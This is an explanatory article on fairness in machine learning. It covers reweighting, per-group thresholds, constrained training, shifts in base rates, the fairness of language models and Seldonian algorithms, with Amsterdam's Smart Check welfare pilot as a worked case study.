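If two groups have different base rates but the same average score $x$ for people in the negative class and $y$ for people in the positive class, the scores can be calibrated within both groups only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly satisfying all three conditions (calibration and equal averages for each class) requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as software, and they do not recommend which condition to give up.

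### Reweighting the training data

Once a builder has chosen a definition, there are three places to enforce it: in the data, during training, or in the decisions afterward. Kamiran and Calders change the data. Their reweighing method gives each training example a weight that depends on its group $s$ and its label $y$. The documentation of the Holistic AI software library gives the formula as the expected probability of that combination divided by the observed one, where the expected probability assumes that group and label are independent:

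$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(S=s)\,P(Y=y)}{P(S=s,\,Y=y)}$$

Kamiran and Calders use a table of ten job applicants, in which four of five men and two of five women were hired. The weights are:

| | Number | Expected | Observed | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, not hired | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Women, hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 3 |
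| Women, not hired | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted table, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes. Any program that accepts weights can train on it, and the finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. Amsterdam later used reweighting on its welfare model.

The method guarantees parity only in the weighted training table, since the columns that the model still uses may differ between men and women.

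Kamiran and Calders also calculated how much accuracy a model loses by achieving parity. If a perfect predictor has to keep its overall acceptance rate, narrowing the gap between two equally large groups by one percentage point lowers accuracy by half a point. Closing the 40-point gap among the ten applicants therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points, or two predictions, because the model must reject one man who was hired and accept one woman who was rejected. Accuracy here is measured against the old decisions, so if those were discriminatory, some of the "errors" may be improvements.

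### Adjusting thresholds afterward

Hardt and colleagues apply a separate decision threshold to the model's scores for each group, without changing the data or the model. One threshold per group is normally enough for equal opportunity, because lowering a group's threshold approves more of its borrowers who would repay, until their approval rate matches that of other groups.

Equalized odds requires two rates to match at once, and there may be no pair of thresholds that does this. Suppose a lender's model is less accurate for group B:

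| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% |
| Group B | 70% | 30% |

If the lender cannot improve its predictions for group B, it can still equalize the rates by making its decisions for group A less accurate. It refuses a random sixth of the group A applicants it would have approved and approves a random sixth of those it would have refused. The approval rates for group A become 70% and 30%. If the lender has a full range of scores, it can randomize only the decisions for applicants who score between two thresholds.

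Tang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Attainability and Optimality* that a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. They also worry about using randomness in high-stakes decisions, since two applicants with identical files could get different answers.

To see what each definition costs, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with default rates for four racial groups. They assumed a lender that profits from any group of borrowers in which at least 82% do not default:

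| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity made them more likely to qualify than those groups. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict.

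Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability given all the features and the group, no method can produce a better classifier than threshold adjustment under the same constraint. If the score is only close to the true probability, the result is still nearly optimal. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) shows that group thresholds are also optimal under a wider class of constraints, with randomization for people exactly at a threshold.

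The main objection is that the decision-maker has to know each person's group and hold the groups to different standards. Kamiran and Calders consider it contradictory to use sex in a decision that is not supposed to depend on it, and note that a company may have to defend such decisions in court. A lender may also not know which group an applicant belongs to.

### Training as a game with prices

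A builder who cannot use the group at decision time can put the constraint into training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, do this with any program that accepts a separate cost for each decision on each example, as in cost-sensitive classification. They set up a game between a learner, who chooses classifiers, and a second player, who sets a price for each kind of violation. The learner tries to minimize the following sum, and the second player tries to maximize it:

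$$L(Q,\lambda) = \text{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(Q) - c_k\big)$$

Here $Q$ is a classifier or a random mixture of classifiers, $\text{err}(Q)$ is its error rate, $\gamma_k(Q)$ is the size of violation $k$, $c_k$ is the size the builder will tolerate, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty weight on that violation. The weights cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed a limit $B$.

If the constraint is demographic parity between two equally large groups, and the lender's first classifier refuses group B too often, the second player raises the penalty for that violation, say to 0.2. In the learner's training data, this adds 0.2 to the loss for refusing anyone in group B and subtracts 0.2 from the loss for refusing anyone in group A, compared with a loss of 1 for an ordinary mistake.

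The learner then trains a new classifier with these penalties. If the applicant's group is an input, the penalties produce a separate threshold for each group. The classifier refuses an applicant from group B only when the chance of default is at least 60%, and one from group A when it is at least 40%. If the inputs include the part of town but not the group, the thresholds vary by location instead. In the south, where 90% of applicants come from group B, refusals carry an average extra penalty of 0.16, so the threshold rises to 58%. In the north it falls to 42%. The model now uses location as a proxy in the opposite direction, which also changes the treatment of the few group A applicants in the south.

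The second player measures how much the new classifier violates each constraint, then raises the penalties for the violated constraints and lowers the others. The two players repeat their steps many times. The algorithm keeps running averages of the classifiers and the penalties, and stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by choosing differently.

The result is a mixture of classifiers, and the lender draws one at random for each new applicant. A single classifier may not meet the target. Suppose one classifier refuses group B 12 points more often than group A, and another, trained with a slightly higher penalty, refuses group B 6 points less often than group A. Using the first for a third of applicants and the second for the rest gives an average gap of zero. Mixing also makes the sum linear in the learner's choice, which guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.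 For builders who need a single classifier, Agarwal and colleagues offer a search over fixed penalties, which loses some accuracy or fairness.

They prove that, with high probability, the mixture's error rate on new cases from the same population is close to that of the best mixture that satisfies the constraints, and its violations on those cases exceed the tolerated level by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$ plus a sampling error. For most families of classifiers, the sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples in each group, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000.

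The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for every setting of the fairness penalties, but real programs can only approximate this. The method also cannot enforce equal precision, because the people each statistic covers must be fixed in advance, and precision covers the people the classifier flags. If a builder imposes conflicting fairness definitions, the proof guarantees nothing.

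### Which method works best

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with other methods on datasets about incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, each covering between 7,918 and 60,420 people. Most of the methods reduced the gap between groups considerably with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch occupation data. Reweighting often left a substantial gap. Threshold adjustment left no detectable gap, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did when its gap was equally small.

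Cruz and Hardt (2023) reached a different conclusion about thresholds in a much larger comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data with up to 2.3 million rows. Adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method, including the reductions method, at every level of equalized odds.

Cruz and Hardt point to two flaws in earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers usually required threshold adjustment to equalize error rates across groups exactly, which lowers accuracy, while allowing other methods some slack in meeting the constraint. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could appear better because its model was more accurate to begin with. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each constrained model by choosing the group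 thresholds that maximized its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the underlying scores were and allowed any two models to be compared at the same level of slack.

The result fits the theory, since boosted trees on large tables probably come close to the true probabilities. Tang and Zhang prove that constrained training can never do worse than adjusting a classifier's yes-or-no answers. The result is consistent with that proof because Cruz and Hardt adjust scores, which carry more information. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, which did not include text or images, the reductions method also took about ten times as long as ordinary training. For tabular data, the remaining reason to constrain training is that the decision-maker is unable or not allowed to use group membership.

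### When a constraint holds only on the training data

Because of overfitting, a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data but violate it on new people from the same population. For example, a model that memorized its training data would have an error rate of zero for every group in that data, even if its error rates for new people were very unequal.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, saw a mild version of this with a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Even without a constraint, the network exceeded the permitted gap by only 0.4 percentage points on the training data, but by 4.6 points on the test data.

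Their remedy is to give the two players of the game different data. The learner fits the classifier to one half of the training set, and the second player uses the other half to measure constraint violations and set the penalties for them. A neural network may have thousands of weights that can fit noise in the first half, but only a few penalties are fitted to the second, so there is much less room for overfitting there.

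In one version of the method, if there are $m$ constraints and the losses are scaled to a range of length 1, the violations on the second half differ from the true ones by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10/\epsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of examples in that half and $\epsilon$ is the precision of the optimization. With four constraints, 10,000 examples, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4 percentage points. The size of the model does not appear in the formula.

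The theorem requires an idealized training procedure, so Cotter and colleagues tested a simpler one without a guarantee. The table gives averages over 100 random splits. A violation is the number of percentage points by which a model missed its worst constraint on test data, and a negative number means that it met them all with room to spare:

| Data | Violation, no constraint | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
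|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 30.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Incomes | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Splitting the data reduced the violation in three of the four cases and raised the error rate in the same three, probably because the learner had only half as many examples. It made no difference for the business listings, where the program did not fully meet its 19 constraints even during training. The neural networks used for incomes and COMPAS were deliberately larger than necessary, to make overfitting worse, so splitting might help less with a simpler model.

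### Subgroups and other things group averages hide

A model can treat every listed group equally and still treat some people very unequally. Suppose it flags people as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Group B | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Suppose a model flags half of the men, half of the women, half of group A and half of group B. It satisfies demographic parity for sex and for group, yet it could flag every man in group A and no woman in it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

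Adding the four combinations to the list of groups works for two attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 full combinations, many with hardly any members. For a subgroup of 50 people, Hoeffding's margin for a single rate is 19 percentage points, so a builder could not distinguish a serious violation from chance.

Kearns and colleagues instead search for the subgroup that the model treats worst. They prove that this search is equivalent to learning a rule that predicts the model's decisions slightly better than chance. Suppose a model flags half of all people but 70% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. A rule that predicts "flagged" for members of the subgroup and "not flagged" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time. A program that learns to predict the model's decisions can therefore also find mistreated subgroups.

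The problem is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning programs often solve it well enough. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and colleagues use such a program as an auditor, which replaces the player that sets the penalties in the game and reports the worst violation in each round. The survey also cites 2019 experiments in which models that met ordinary fairness constraints often still had substantial violations in subgroups.

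Someone still has to decide which subgroups the auditor may consider. Alabdulmohsin proves that no deterministic classifier can treat, say, men and women equally within every subset of people, unless it gives nearly everyone the same answer or the features carry no information about sex. In all other cases, a critic could assemble a subset in which the flagged people are mostly women and the unflagged people are mostly men.

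Another reply is to stop comparing groups and require that similar individuals get similar treatment. This protects people whatever subgroup they belong to, but someone has to define "similar", and people who disagree about which group differences are fair will probably disagree about the definition too.

Group statistics also leave out the reasons for a model's decisions. Hardt and colleagues show this with two hypothetical cases. In one, the best score combines a person's financial record with race, or with a stand-in for race such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score is the person's wealth, which differs between races and fully determines the chance of repayment. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but the joint statistics of race, score and repayment are identical, so a test that uses only those statistics cannot distinguish the two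 scores. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, but do not treat the absence of a violation as proof of fairness.

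## Fairness constraints when the population or the use changes

The guarantees for fairness constraints assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. In 2023 Amsterdam tried a welfare model on applicants who differed from its training cases. The builders had removed a bias from the model, but in the trial it was biased in the opposite direction.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

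When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate.

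Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative newsroom. The city handed over its code, but European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned totals for each group.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, so its builders could see how each feature affected the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, number of addresses and earlier benefits. The builders left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

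The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labeled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", a category that the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training data also included only people whom a caseworker had found suspicious, so Amsterdam had the same problem as a lender that sees outcomes only for the loans it approves.

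The city chose to equalize the number of wrongly flagged people in each group as a share of the whole group. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation harms people, so every group should bear the same burden relative to its size. The first model did not meet this standard:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
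| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 53.04% | 34.58% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but the model's flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city rejected this last comparison, which covered only flagged people, because in its view the comparison measured efficiency and ignored the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

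The city's measure is also different from the false positive rate in equalized odds. If a share $p$ of a group merits investigation, then

$$\text{share of the group wrongly flagged} = (1-p)\times FPR$$

About 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch applicants merited investigation (the first row of the table divided by the second). If the city had brought both groups to 15% on its own measure, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant who needed none.

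### Reweighting and the pilot

To test the model in practice, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, made more wrong referrals of women and Dutch nationals.

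In response, the city reweighted the training data, much as Kamiran and Calders propose. Among the cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. Among the cases that did not, it did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

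The city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and that gap remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened the difference. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, probably because the retrained model flagged only the riskier non-Dutch applicants, whose flags had already been more reliable.

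When base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity rules out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

The pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.) This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking applications that merited investigation.

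In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that Smart Check treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

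A council of benefit recipients and advocates wrote in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect smaller groups such as women with a migration background.

### What explains the result

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were positive, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applicants merit investigation, and nothing else differs between the two populations, Elkan's correction for base rates turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

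Raising the threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, though. The cause is unknown, but chance may have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of the women and 13.5% of the men, the women's rate would be 3 percentage points, or 22%, higher than the men's. The 95% margin of error for that difference is about 3.5 points, so it could appear even if the model treated women and men equally.

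Reweighting may also have overcorrected. The city chose its weights to offset a difference between nationalities in past investigations. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same weights would have biased the model in the opposite direction. This could explain the reversal by nationality. The city had not reweighted by sex, but retraining can still change gaps that the weights did not target, as it did for parents.

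The records make it hard to choose among these explanations. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the audit, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced them, so the city could not compare the two.

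### Which criteria survive a change in base rates

The base rates of two groups can also change by different amounts, for instance when a recession raises the default rate more in one group than in the other. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out how this affects each fairness criterion. They assume that within each group, only the proportion of people with the outcome changes, while the features of people with the outcome, and of people without it, are distributed as before.

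Under this assumption, a fixed model keeps its true positive rate, $TPR$, and its false positive rate, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. A model that satisfies equalized odds therefore continues to satisfy it. The share of a group that the model flags depends on the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\,TPR + (1-\pi)\,FPR$$

Take a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. If a group's base rate rises from 30% to 50%, the results are:

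| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the group flagged | 38% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 80% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 14% | 10% |

Suppose groups A and B both start in the left column, and only group B moves to the right column. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity now fails by 12 points, and precision differs by 17 points between the groups.

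Amsterdam's measure, in the last row, also drifts. A city that monitored it would see a new bias against group A, although people who needed no investigation would have the same 20% chance of being flagged in both groups. A change in base rates could therefore have moved Amsterdam's measure without any change in how the model treated these people. Whether this happened in the pilot is unknown.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that such drift is hard to avoid. Suppose a model flags equal shares of groups 0 and 1, and then both base rates change. If the model is informative about both groups, demographic parity survives only if

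$$\frac{\pi_0'-\pi_0}{\pi_1'-\pi_1} = \frac{TPR_1-FPR_1}{TPR_0-FPR_0}$$

where the primes mark the new base rates. When the model has the same error rates in both groups, both base rates have to change by the same number of points. If the difference between the true and false positive rates is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, the second group's base rate has to change twice as much, which would be a coincidence.

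In the researchers' simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They constructed the data to satisfy their assumption, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show how often real changes satisfy that assumption.

A builder who needs demographic parity can adjust the thresholds without waiting for new labels. If the model above starts flagging 44% of a group and its error rates have not changed, the group's base rate must be (0.44 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 40%. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct the model's probabilities and choose a new threshold for each group. On census data with artificially shifted base rates, their method reduced the demographic-parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The method requires the decision-maker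 to know each person's group. In another test, enforcing demographic parity raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

Equalized odds would not necessarily have fixed Amsterdam's model. Past applicants who were investigated unnecessarily had probably given a caseworker some reason for suspicion, such as an unusual address history. Most ordinary applicants who need no investigation have nothing like that in their files. Because the two sets of applicants differ despite having the same label, a false positive rate measured on past investigations may not hold for ordinary applicants.

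### Certificates for bounded changes

Another approach is to calculate how large the gap between groups could become if the population changed by a limited amount. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) derive such a bound, or certificate, in *From Fragile to Certified*. Its simplest form gives the largest gap that could result if each person's features moved by at most a distance $\delta$.

A change of at most $\delta$ can alter the decisions only for people within $\delta$ of the model's decision boundary. Suppose a model flags 40% of group A and 35% of group B. Suppose also that 3% of group A are unflagged but within $\delta$ of the boundary, and 4% of group B are flagged but within $\delta$. In the worst case, the model would flag 43% of group A and 31% of group B after the change, and the gap would grow from 5 points to 12. If 12 points is tolerable, the builder can accept any change of at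 most $\delta$ without knowing in advance what it will be.

Another version limits the average movement across the whole population, so some people can move further than others. This makes small groups harder to protect, because a change concentrated in a small group can alter its flag rate considerably while barely affecting the average.

With enough data, a certificate calculated from a sample also bounds, with high probability, the gap in the population the sample came from. Ehyaei and colleagues tested this with applications for home-equity credit. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew 1,000 records, trained a model on them and compared its estimated gap with the gap in the full dataset. The ordinary estimates varied widely, while the worst-case estimate was usually at least as large as the true gap.

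The certificate assumes that each group's size and base rate stay fixed and that the recorded labels are correct. It therefore covers the changes that Asiaee and Aryan rule out, but not those they allow. A builder who expects both kinds would need a different guarantee. Amsterdam had unreliable labels and a large difference in base rates, so this certificate would not have covered its pilot.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider a change in the mix of groups, using as one example a model that gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%. Under demographic parity, both groups would have the same rate, so the overall rate would be the same for any mix.

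One method trains many models on reweighted versions of the data, each version imitating a different population mix. It then searches for the combination of models with the lowest error whose overall rate stays near a chosen target across the range of mixes. The builder does not need to know which mix the model will be used on. But for demographic parity, the guarantee assumes that the distribution of features and outcomes within each group stays the same.

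Taturyan and colleagues trained income models on census data from California and tested them in 11 other states. Their method stayed closer to the target rate than the alternatives, but the rate still varied somewhat between states, which presumably differ in more than their racial composition. On another census dataset, their method lost more accuracy than competing methods when required to meet demographic parity.

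### Models without a fixed population or task

All of these results start from a known population and describe what happens when it changes. Someone has to choose that population, and can't do so on statistical grounds alone. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report on this problem by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts concludes that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine the right reference population or whether the difference is justified.

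A general-purpose language model may have no natural reference population. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model cannot meet the established definitions of fairness, even with better measurements. They base this argument on the model's training text, its many uses and the way developers combine it with other models.

A lender can delete the column for gender, but the text that trains a language model is full of references to personal characteristics. Anthis and colleagues give an example sentence in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Pronouns and dialect can also reveal a writer's personal characteristics. Nobody could remove every such clue from a large body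 of text and still have useful training data.

This argument is convincing about training, but losing the ability to delete a column matters less than it seems to, because deleting one never removed its proxies from a classical model. A builder can also still remove a name from the input for a particular decision, even though the model learned about names in training.

The stronger argument is that a pretrained model has many uses, and a fairness constraint that suits one may not suit another. Demographic parity needs a population, equalized odds also needs correct labels, and both need a list of groups. The population, labels and groups differ between a hiring tool in Singapore and a medical assistant in Brazil. A model that ignored gender everywhere might suit a lender, but it would be worse at answering medical questions or editing an email about a conflict between a man and a woman. Individual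 fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, would need a separate definition of "similar" for every use.

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem supports part of this argument, because its two sets of base rates could describe two cities as well as two years. A fixed classifier that meets demographic parity in one city will usually violate it in another city where the groups have different base rates than in the first. Anthis and colleagues cite a broader result by Lechner and colleagues (2021), that no nontrivial model can be fair for every possible population. But a model doesn't need to work for every possible population, and the method of Taturyan and colleagues shows that a guarantee can cover a limited range of populations.

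A language model also need not behave as one fixed classifier, because a user can describe the context in the prompt. Anthis and colleagues accept that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in each context. The evidence so far is not encouraging. In the Japanese résumé study by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), the instruction to disregard names and gender barely narrowed the gap. Separate thresholds for each use might work better than an instruction.

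The argument about combining models rests on earlier work by Dwork and Ilvento (2019), which found that two fair models can form an unfair system. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen résumés and another to score written answers, and each passes half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass both tests. In group B, passing one test is unrelated to passing the other:

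| | Pass the résumé screen | Pass the written test | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each model meets demographic parity, but group A is twice as likely to pass both tests. The same would happen with two logistic regressions, so the problem is not specific to language models. The employer can detect the disparity by measuring who passes both tests, but a company that supplies only one of the models cannot.

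Anthis and colleagues also point out that a definition of fairness can stop applying when the product changes. A search engine can try to distribute visits fairly among websites, but if a chatbot uses those websites to explain how to roast coffee beans, their owners may get no visits. The old standard would still be met, since every site would get the same number of visits, but none of the owners would benefit.

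Despite its title, the paper does not offer a mathematical proof. It acknowledges that new definitions might avoid the difficulties, and it leaves open how far a model could partly satisfy the existing ones. Its argument is persuasive against certifying a language model as fair without naming a use. The argument is much weaker against a claim that a model is fair for one particular use, and the paper itself recommends evaluating models in specific contexts.

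### Measuring fairness for one use

An employer that uses one version of a model, with one prompt, to score applicants for one kind of job has a specific task and population. If it knows the applicants' groups, it can compare how often the model recommends people from each group. It can also compare the scores of résumés that are identical except for the name, as Hoffstedde and colleagues did. This test measures how names affect scores in that use, without requiring a general definition of a fair language model.

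The name test does not measure equalized odds or equal opportunity, because the employer would need to know which applicants would have done the job well, including those it turned away. Loan records like those in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) do contain outcomes. If they also listed each borrower's group, a lender could calculate a language model's false positive rates, miss rates and precision for each group, as for any other classifier. It could also set a separate threshold for each group, where the law allows. The results would cover only borrowers like those the lender had already approved.

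A result for one use may not hold for another. The earlier résumé studies, for example, found gender gaps in opposite directions. An employer that switches to a newer model, rewrites the prompt or starts recruiting in another country has changed the classifier or the population, and has to measure the gaps again.

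## Testing a constraint on held-out data before release

If an employer measures a gap of 4 percentage points between two groups of applicants, the true gap might be 2 points or 6. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes training algorithms that account for this uncertainty. They release a model only if it passes a statistical test on data not used to choose it, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

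### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas and colleagues call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user describes the unwanted behavior with a function $g$ that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and picks a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. If the algorithm $a$ returns the model $a(D)$ after training on the dataset $D$, it must satisfy

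$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable behavior. The user doesn't have to know the value of $g$ for any particular model, only how to estimate it from data. To limit gender bias in predicted grades, for example, a university could use

$$g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y - y \mid \text{women}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat y - y \mid \text{men}]\,\Big| - \varepsilon$$

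where $\hat y$ is the predicted grade, $y$ is the actual grade, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap in average error that the university will accept.

The algorithm first splits the data into two parts, with 20% of the students in one and 80% in the other. On the smaller part, it looks for the linear model with the lowest squared error among those it predicts will pass the test. It leaves a wide margin in this prediction to allow for overfitting.

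It then tests this one candidate on the larger part. It pairs women with men, subtracts the man's prediction error from the woman's in each pair, and averages the differences. It adds a margin for chance in both directions and returns the model only if the gap is still at most $\varepsilon$.

The margin can come from Hoeffding's bound, which uses only the range of possible values. If grades and predictions run from 0 to 4, the difference between two prediction errors ranges from −8 to 8. With 17,000 pairs and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 0.17 grade points, so no model could pass with a limit of 0.05, even with a measured gap of zero.

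Student's t-test uses the observed spread of the differences instead. If their standard deviation is 1.1, the margin shrinks to about 0.017. But the t-test assumes the average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it "quasi-Seldonian". In their simulation of job applicants, the strict version needed about 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time, and the t-test version needed about 10,000.

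The 95% guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole. If every candidate slightly exceeded the limit, the test would still pass up to 5% of them, and every model the university released would break the limit. The guarantee no longer holds if the university responds to "No Solution Found" by adjusting the candidate and retesting it on the same students' data.

Returning nothing is only safe if there is an acceptable alternative. In another experiment, on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, the algorithm adjusted the formula for insulin doses before meals. The patient kept the old formula unless the data showed with enough confidence that a new one would not make low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a formula that made low blood sugar more common, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm that only penalized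 low blood sugar often returned formulas that made it more common.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the grade constraint on 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The models predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. The Seldonian algorithms used the t-test, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0.05. The table shows the average error for women minus the average error for men, in grade points:

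| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression, weak penalty on the gap | −0.26 |
| Linear regression, strong penalty on the gap | −0.04 |
| Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Seldonian regression, weak penalty | 0.03 |
| Seldonian regression, strong penalty | 0.01 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. None of the models used gender as an input, so the pattern suggests that women earned higher grades than men with the same exam scores. Without that input, a linear model can close this gap only by changing the weights on the exams, for instance by giving more weight to those on which women do relatively well.

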